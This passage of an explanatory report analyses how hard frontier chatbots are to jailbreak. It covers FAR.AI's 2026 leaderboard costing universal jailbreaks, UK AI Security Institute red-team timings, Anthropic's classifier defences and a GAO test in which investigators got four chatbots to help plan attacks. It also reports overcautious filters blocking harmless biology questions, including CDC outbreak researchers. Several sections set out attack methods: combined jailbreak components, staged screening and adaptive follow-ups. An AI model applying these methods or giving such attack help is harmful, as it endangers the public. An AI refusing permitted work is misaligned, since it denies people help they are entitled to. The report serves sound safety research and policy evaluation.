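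These experiments do show that a jailbreak needn't involve technical tools, because everything the models received was text an ordinary user could have typed. A layperson would still have to think of the approach, keep going after a refusal and recognise a useful answer. Many of the novices in Yu and colleagues' study managed this, but with an older model and an easy task.

AI can now supply some of the skill a user lacks. The model that turned 1,200 requests into verse worked from only general instructions and five sample poems, so the user doesn't need to know how to write poetry.

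Repeated attempts can also get a user banned, a risk the success rates don't measure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because sending them harmful material to judge often got accounts suspended.

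## What it costs to find a reliable jailbreak: FAR.AI's 2026 comparison

FAR.AI has tried to measure how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, whereas an attack success rate measures how well a jailbreak works once someone has it. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, launched in July 2026, FAR.AI sent the same attacks to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude or GPT, and estimated that finding one with this kind of search would cost at least $14,200.

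The ranking of the models is well supported, but the prices require more caution. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and the low figures were calculated differently from the high one.

### The harmful requests

FAR.AI used 360 requests, 72 each on chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state an obviously harmful aim. The other half are technical questions in which the information itself is dangerous, whatever reason the user gives. FAR.AI included the technical questions because some test requests are harmful only in their stated motive. Without that motive, the request may be an ordinary question whose answer gives a criminal no special help.

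An AI model wrote the technical requests. Two outside specialists then rated whether each one made scientific sense and whether it could have an innocent purpose. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with industry and teaching.

Before trying any jailbreaks, FAR.AI put every request to each model ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Claude answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. These shares are far lower than for the older set of requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, so FAR.AI's requests give a much more accurate measure of what a jailbreak adds.

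The developers' systems rejected many of these direct requests before the model wrote anything. The shares below are averages over the two kinds of request:

| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
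| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

All four developers block most requests about biological weapons at this stage, but only Anthropic and OpenAI do the same for cyberattacks. A low figure does not mean the model complied. The filters blocked almost none of the chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol in advance, yet the model answered none of them. Since all 360 requests were harmful, the table can't show how often the filters block legitimate questions from chemists or security engineers.

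### How FAR.AI built and screened the attacks

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components. Most came from published research, public code and online communities, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. It usually kept the idea behind a component but wrote a new version, because developers tend to block the exact wording of popular prompts. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI tested a sample.

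Software assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, choosing components that tend to work in practice, without tailoring the attacks to any particular model. Each attack was a fixed message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and did not adapt to the model's replies.

Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI cut this down by testing in three stages, separately for each area:

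1. It tried each combination on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

The first stage needs only 60,000 attempts per model. It has about a 3% chance of discarding a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests and about a 6% chance of passing one that works on 20%.

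An AI judge scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass on all three. To check the judge, FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers, so false alarms can't have inflated the results by much. But it missed 23.6% of the true successes. If that error rate applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just qualify. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

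FAR.AI is unlikely to have found nothing on the two strongest models because it missed successful jailbreaks. The check included 100 answers each from an earlier Claude model and an earlier GPT model, and after a second review the human labellers counted none of those 200 as jailbreaks.

### What expertise added

These are the combinations that were universal in at least one of the five areas:

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) |
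|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. The expert had half as many tries, so the share of combinations that were universal is a better measure than the raw count. An expert-guided combination was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Finding a universal jailbreak by drawing combinations at random would take an average of 16 tries for Grok and 56 for Gemini. With the expert's choices, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2.

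Many of the expert-guided jailbreaks also worked in three or more areas, while most of those from the random search worked in only one.

The expert's attacks seem to have exploited the same kind of weakness as the random ones, though. Both did best in almost the same combinations of model and area (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini). The expert mainly knew which few components were worth including. That is a fairly small amount to know, and an automated search could probably learn much of it from its own results.

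Expertise therefore made the weaker models quicker to break, but a person with the software could break them without it. The same expertise produced no jailbreak that met the threshold against Claude and GPT. FAR.AI got the same result with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the two companies' safeguards predate their latest releases.

Compared with Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 had as many universal jailbreaks or more in every area except biology, and more overall under random search.

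Biology was the exception. The random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. The expert's combinations produced none on Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten on Grok 4.3. Biology is also the area where all four developers' filters reject most direct requests before the model answers, which suggests that the filters help.

The judge's errors could explain some of this, because it performed worst in biology. It missed a third of the true successes there, and at that rate a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the threshold. But the same judge counted ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so strong ones could still pass, and the drop to zero on Grok 4.5 is probably a real improvement.

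### How the cost formula works

FAR.AI's main cost model imagines an attacker on a budget who needs just one universal jailbreak. The attacker goes through candidate combinations in random order, gives each a quick test of eight attempts, and drops any that succeed on fewer than half. Survivors get a full test of 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The cost is roughly:

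cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × average attempts per candidate

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the model's input and output text. The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It is the size of the smallest test that has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one with a true rate of 85%.

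As an invented example, suppose that each attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the quick test. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and those that pass get 95 more, for a total of 103. The average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so testing 50 candidates takes 875 attempts and costs $87.50. Giving all 50 the full test immediately would take 5,150 attempts and cost $515.

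The formula also raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are very similar. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is a sensible way to think about exposure, but it fits this attacker less well, because someone drawing at random from a fixed pool finds a first success just as quickly whether or not the successes are similar. The adjustment makes more sense as an allowance for a developer who might block a whole group of jailbreaks at once.

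### Where the $14,200 comes from

Universal jailbreaks could still exist even though 1,000 random combinations included none, but the result supports 95% confidence that they make up no more than about 0.3% of all possible combinations. If a share p of combinations were universal, the chance of missing all of them in 1,000 independent draws would be (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% at p = 0.3% and lower for any higher share. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is close to three divided by the number of trials. By the same rule, the expert's 500 failures are consistent with a share of up to 0.6% among combinations chosen in the same way.

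A share of 0.3% means one universal jailbreak in about 334 candidates. Fully testing all of them would take 334 × 103, or about 34,400, attempts. FAR.AI does not state the price per attempt behind its bound, but dividing $14,200 by 34,400 gives about 41 cents. If the true share is lower than 0.3%, the search would cost more, and if no combination works, it would never succeed.

FAR.AI gives the same minimum cost for every model and area in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The figure is also the same whether or not the attacker uses the quick test, which is odd because the quick test exists to save money. An attacker who dropped nearly every failing candidate after eight attempts would need only about 2,700 attempts, or roughly $1,100 at 41 cents each. The published minimum seems to assume that almost every candidate gets the full test, so it looks too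 high for an attacker who uses the quick test.

This affects FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold, which compares $14,200 with $58. A fairer comparison uses FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who also gives every candidate the full test. A universal jailbreak then costs between $719 and $954 on Grok, depending on the area, and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini, excluding biology. By this measure, Claude and GPT cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok, and at least two to seven times as much as Gemini. The true gaps could be far larger, since nobody knows how far the real cost for Claude and GPT exceeds the lower bound. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried.

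### Why Grok's cyber price is both $24 and $206

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks at $24, but the full report's table for the budget-conscious attacker puts it at $206. Both figures come from the random search.

The $24 is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the search in that area by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The overall prices of $58 and $278 are averages too. Multiplying them by the number of jailbreaks implies that the whole random search cost about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The price for one area can be lower than the overall price because the overall count includes each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several areas.

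The $206 comes from the cost formula, which is stricter than the average. The formula discounts jailbreaks that resemble each other, while the average counts every variant as a separate find. It also treats a jailbreak that barely reaches 75% as likely to fail the full test. Finally, the formula's imagined attacker lacks the middle stage of 24 requests that FAR.AI used in its own search to remove weak candidates cheaply.

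| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For someone who needs one dependable jailbreak, these estimates are better than the averages. Whether the cost is $24 or $206 matters little for judging the risk from Grok, because almost anyone who wanted to misuse a model could afford either.

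FAR.AI's publicity is less precise than its report in two places. The announcement describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area tested. In the report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and none of the jailbreaks from the random search was universal in biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), opens by stating that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". Neither had a universal jailbreak, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests without a jailbreak.

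### What the prices leave out

The prices cover only the fees for using the model. FAR.AI's staff had already collected and rewritten the components, written the software that combines them, assembled the test requests and built a judge to score the answers. According to the announcement, anyone could find some of the components in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Turning them into a working system would take much longer, and a low-skill user could not do it without help. FAR.AI acknowledges that for attackers without its tools, the figures show only which models are harder to break, not how much breaking them would actually cost.

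The result still matters for low-skill users because only one person has to build such a tool. The random search did not rely on judgement about which combinations would work, so someone who obtained similar software could run it with very little knowledge of jailbreaking.

The formula also leaves out account bans, although even the cheapest search involves sending a developer hundreds of requests about weapons or hacking.

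The prices may overstate what some attackers would need to spend. A universal jailbreak has to work on three quarters of the requests in an area, but someone with one question needs only one answer. A combination that succeeded on 30% of requests would usually fail FAR.AI's first stage, but it could still be enough for that person. So finding no universal jailbreaks on Claude and GPT does not show that every individual request failed.

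FAR.AI did not test whether the answers were correct or whether they would help anyone do harm. The people who checked the judge were specialists in jailbreaking, not in chemistry or weapons. They accepted a technical answer if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, so a detailed answer with a fatal mistake could count as a success. FAR.AI argues that the models were too far apart for a loss of accuracy to change their ranking. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the count of 385 universal jailbreaks still does not measure danger.

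### The Minimal Standard and attacks that adapt

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model's safeguards to prevent any known or easily found combination of these components from reliably producing usable help with the five kinds of threat. FAR.AI presents this as a minimum that a model could meet and still be insecure. A model that fails it is open to attacks that other companies have already learned to stop, mostly with several layers of defence. The results for Claude and GPT are good evidence that the standard can be met. FAR.AI thinks every leading developer should meet it, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

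The standard's main gap is adaptive attacks, in which a person or program reads each refusal, changes the approach and tries again. FAR.AI left these out because they cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, openly acknowledges choosing a test that is not the hardest possible.

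Ordinary people also adapt to refusals, as the novices in Yu and colleagues' study did. A fixed set of attacks can be a poor measure of how well a model withstands this. For eight of the 15 models that Conley and Chang tested, the success rates for single prompts and for conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points, though the attacks themselves also differed.

Both models that held up in July had failed against other methods. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had addressed by the time it restored access on 1 July. FAR.AI tested the restored version about two weeks later.

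In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker comparing the safety of AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release, since such rankings can go out of date within months. F5, a company that sells security products, runs a separate index. In August, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest, which matches FAR.AI's order. In a later version of the index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 ranks third at its high reasoning setting. F5 uses different attacks and scoring, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test, but it suggests that the $58 price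 for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 may be far too low for its successor.

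## How added defences changed the time needed: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

FAR.AI sent every model the same fixed attacks, so its results don't show how long the best-protected models would last against someone who learns from each refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests this by having its specialists pose as attackers and counting the hours of work they need to find a universal jailbreak.

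### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (18 December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers tried to get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. Bypassing the safeguards took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

The two models also required different work. The testers found and applied a publicly known weakness on the first, but had to invent a jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes is therefore the time an expert took to look up and apply a known attack, and it is unclear how long the testers would have needed if that attack had failed.

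Two models are too few to show how fast the whole industry is improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as "between model generations", which sounds like a comparison of one company's older and newer models. But the institute doesn't name the models or say that one company made both, so part of the gap may be a difference between companies.

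Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave two more comparisons in a talk on 1 December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

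Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that testers, according to Davies, have responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours in 2025 therefore probably reflects stronger safeguards than seven hours would have in 2023.

The testers also have inside help, as they did with GPT-5.6. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with no guardrails and internal guidance on its policies. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. Such access helped government testers find a universal jailbreak of Claude so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

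### Why the times rose

Davies credits the improvement more to companies' investment in defences than to models becoming cleverer. The best evidence for this is the comparison within one model. The model was equally capable whichever subject the testers asked about, but its biology safeguards took them about 30 times as long to bypass because the developer had put extra work into them.

UK AISI also compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result doesn't show what protects against biological misuse in particular, but it suggests that greater capability alone does little to help models resist jailbreaks. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer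 uses a weaker model to monitor it.

The institute lists several defences that preceded the longer bypass times, including better refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster fixes for newly found jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for policymakers, calls this layering "defence-in-depth", which is meant to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

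Training alone can still make a large difference. OpenAI attributes much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests to new training techniques, and those scores were for the model without its classifiers.

Developers had good reasons to start with biology. Misuse could be catastrophic, and UK AISI suggests that subjects with fewer innocent uses are easier to protect without blocking useful work. Even in biology, the safeguards had gaps, and the testers found some malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

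OpenAI has since extended strong protection to cybersecurity. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, finding a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied took six hours of expert work. The jailbreak also worked in long tasks where the model acts with little supervision. OpenAI then changed the safeguards but gave the institute a wrongly configured version, so the testers couldn't check whether the final product was any better protected.

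Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks the institute had found, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security company.

### Turning a written policy into a filter

The best-documented of these defences is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains its filters from a written policy, which it calls a constitution:

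1. Anthropic writes down which kinds of content in a subject area are harmful and which are acceptable.
2. It uses these rules to generate a large set of artificial examples of both.
3. It creates altered versions of the examples, so that the filter learns to recognise a harmful request in different forms, and adds a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.
4. It trains one classifier to screen what the user types and another to screen the answer as the main model writes it.

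The second classifier can stop an answer partway through, which matters when a request looked harmless but the answer does not. When Anthropic learns of a new threat or finds that the filter is blocking useful work, it can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

This first system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic. One classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer, so the system could miss exchanges that are recognisably harmful only when both are seen together.

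*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement developed at Anthropic. The researchers paid people to attack successive versions of it. Attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as the answer from a model with no safeguards. The researchers called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

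| System | Queries sent by attackers | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per high-risk jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first generation succeeded on all eight questions, and by the attackers' own estimates these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak succeeded on all eight against the combined classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. These differences are based on very few jailbreaks. If the first two systems had been equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the number of high-risk jailbreaks about a quarter of the time.

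The saving in computing power is much clearer. The combined classifier needed about 50% more than the first generation. The two-stage version cut that by a factor of 5.4, partly by having a small classifier check everything and send only the most suspicious tenth of traffic to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a very simple classifier that uses the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. This version needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the combined classifier. If the first generation's 23% is a fair starting point, that is around 1% of the computing power needed to run the model.

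Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Attackers then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to bypass it, and none found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

That is a strong result, but others could still find such a jailbreak of the final version, as happened with the two-stage version. The paid attackers had found no jailbreak of the two-stage version that answered every question in full detail, but experts outside the paid programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

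Some jailbreaks that got past the first generation of defences also made the model's answers less accurate. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Defenders can't count on this loss of accuracy, though, because UK AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as an unprotected model would give.

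### What the extra hours mean for low-skill users

Low-skill users mostly depend on jailbreaks that other people have found, and added defences stop those first. A public attack was enough to bypass the safeguards of the model that took the institute 10 minutes. The model that took seven hours required a new attack, which most people who paste prompts from a website can't develop. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack. The institute gives no timings for novices, so this is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

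One answer might not be enough for a novice. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems specific to their work, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down even if they got a few answers.

The institute's experts, however, had broken every system they tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As with FAR.AI's software, a user of such a tool might need to know much less than its makers.

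A low-skill user can more easily switch to a less protected model. In the institute's 2025 tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some new models, and FAR.AI found a similar divide between well-protected and poorly protected models in July 2026. Models with downloadable weights are even easier to misuse, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

Strong safeguards on one model are more useful when no other model is as capable. UK AISI argues that safeguards on the most advanced models can delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, even if experts can bypass them. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The length of the delay depends on how quickly less protected models catch up. In 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

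### The legitimate users who get blocked

A biologist may find a filter intolerable even if most users never notice it, because the 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100 concerns biology or chemistry and that every wrongful block falls on those requests. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean blocking 5% of them, and the first generation's 0.38% would mean blocking 38%.

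Anthropic accepted far more wrongful blocking when it launched Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless, because it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. When a question triggered the filter, a less capable Claude model answered it instead.

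Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the filter on new examples. In its tests, the updated filter, announced on 7 August, diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should benefit most. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

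The Next Web reports a more serious case, in which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak linked to the cruise ship MV Hondius, on which the CDC (2026) gave a public update in May. The Next Web doesn't say how many requests Claude blocked or whether the outbreak response suffered. The case shows that safeguards can hinder public health researchers, but not how often this happens.

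OpenAI's biology tests show how the balance can shift from one model to the next. These scores are for the models' own responses, without the classifiers:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests. By GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals had almost disappeared, but unsafe responses to severe requests had risen from 3.9% to 5.7%. Whether that trade-off is good seems to depend on whether the classifiers catch most of the extra unsafe answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI executives had told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to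 avoid blocking health researchers.

### Vetted access

Some requests are ambiguous no matter how good the filter is. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help with a grant proposal for work that would make a virus more transmissible. Such research can lead to vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous, and Anthropic blocked the request.

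Developers have responded by considering who is asking. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks the identity of security professionals and gives them help that it blocks for everyone else, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to several Claude models with looser restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it added a scheme, developed with the US government, for scientists who need the advanced biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1.

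Vetting lets a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without shutting out every specialist. It works less well for people who can't easily prove what they do, such as students or independent researchers, and for people who need access in an emergency but haven't already applied. It also gives attackers a reason to steal or borrow a verified account.

Developers can also change what they allow the public to do. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Part of the reduction came from letting ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the filter became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

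OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A person who keeps trying jailbreaks may therefore face a stricter model well before losing their account.

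## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots using ordinary accounts and without telling the companies. The UK institute's testers, by contrast, are specialists who get inside help from developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each took less than 12 hours to give investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

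The test is good evidence that all four companies' safeguards could fail against determined outsiders. It is weaker evidence about low-skill users, and it did not measure how much the chatbots helped.

### How GAO ran the test

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, requested the study. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four most-used platforms and assigned two at random to each scenario. Investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

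GAO calls the platforms A, B, C and D in its results and withholds the prompts so that nobody can use the report as a guide. This also makes the findings hard for others to check. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

All four platforms refused some of the requests. *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun*, a report by the Albanian news outlet Albeu, says the investigators began with prepared questions, which produced nothing harmful. They then asked follow-up questions based on the chatbots' replies and got increasingly specific answers. GAO says only that they used common techniques for bypassing safeguards. FAR.AI left this kind of adaptive attack out of its comparison, so the two tests complement each other.

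IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Neither response stopped the investigators from getting the information. A late suspension could still help prevent an attack if the company also alerted the police, since someone with a plan still has to carry it out.

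### How skilled the investigators were

The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, and as people who knew little about AI, according to Albeu. They knew more than this role implied. GAO had published a briefing on the main types of jailbreak the year before, and the team could consult experts on the scenarios. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for the study, directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity.

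GAO's testers were probably much less skilled at jailbreaking than the UK institute's specialists, and they had no inside knowledge of the safeguards. But their goal was easier, because they needed one plan from each platform while the UK testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. GAO's 12 hours therefore can't be compared with the UK institute's seven.

The closest comparison is with the novices in Yu and colleagues' study. They adapted to refusals in much the same way as GAO's investigators, but they were only asking an older model for a fake news story. The investigators got past the safeguards of much newer models on a far more serious subject. Together the two studies make it plausible that a persistent beginner could do what the investigators did, but neither tested a beginner on a task like GAO's. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

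The use of paid US accounts may also have made the test easier. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that its moderation varies by account type and that the paid US accounts in the test pose a lower risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A free account might therefore have faced stricter filters. This is only a modest defence, because anyone in the US can pay for a subscription.

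The choice of subjects matters more. In FAR.AI's July tests, only Anthropic's filters stopped most direct requests about explosives, while all four developers' filters stopped most of those about biological weapons. GAO's results are therefore weak evidence of how long the same investigators would have needed to get help with a biological weapon.

### What "largely viable" meant

GAO described the plans as "largely viable" after its investigators researched the details, visited sites and interviewed experts. The experts helped them decide which parts they could check safely. A bomb squad commander reviewed the explosives instructions. Walsh told Cybernews that the commander had confirmed the device would detonate. According to FedScoop, Walsh also said experts had confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect.

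This is a much stronger check than most jailbreak studies make, because a bomb squad commander can often tell whether an answer is right, while an AI judge can tell whether it looks detailed. But investigators modified some steps for safety and did not test every instruction, according to IBTimes UK. GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, and said the success of a real attack would depend on other circumstances.

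The investigators also found mistakes. One proposed date did not match a scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid answers had "some hiccups" while the explosives answers were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. But the mistaken date must have come from the explosives scenario, because GAO's table of results shows that only the two platforms in that scenario suggested exact dates. Walsh was probably referring only to the technical instructions.

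Unlike a novice, GAO's investigators had experts to tell sound instructions from faulty ones. Finding out whether an untrained person could have used the same answers would require trials with novices.

### Where the details came from

The investigators put the plans together themselves, using the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, their outside research and GAO's analysis.

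In reply, GAO pointed to further information in its description of its methods. It added that ChatGPT had eventually provided information someone could use in an attack, and that the study was meant to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

That reply is enough to defend the claim that ChatGPT gave some dangerous help, but it doesn't show how much of a finished plan came from the chatbot. The investigators' approach was realistic, because a real attacker would also combine a chatbot with other sources. Someone with less experience, though, would have less to add and might end up with a worse plan from the same answers.

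OpenAI's review suggests why the two sides disagree. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test, according to IBTimes UK. Walsh said one company, probably OpenAI given the similar number, had sorted the results of more than 300 prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and most of the rest steered the investigators toward something less harmful. FedScoop reports that OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its policies.

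If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses broke OpenAI's rules, which would be a very low attack success rate per prompt. Even so, Walsh said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

Two explanations could reconcile these accounts. Three bad answers may have been enough, in which case even a rare failure is serious when a user can keep asking. Or much of the useful information may have been in answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. That would be harder to fix, because blocking such answers would also block answers to many ordinary questions. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to trace each part of the plan to its source.

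If the investigators sent all 325 prompts within the 12 hours, they averaged about one every two minutes, which takes patience but no technical skill.

### Whether newer models would have refused

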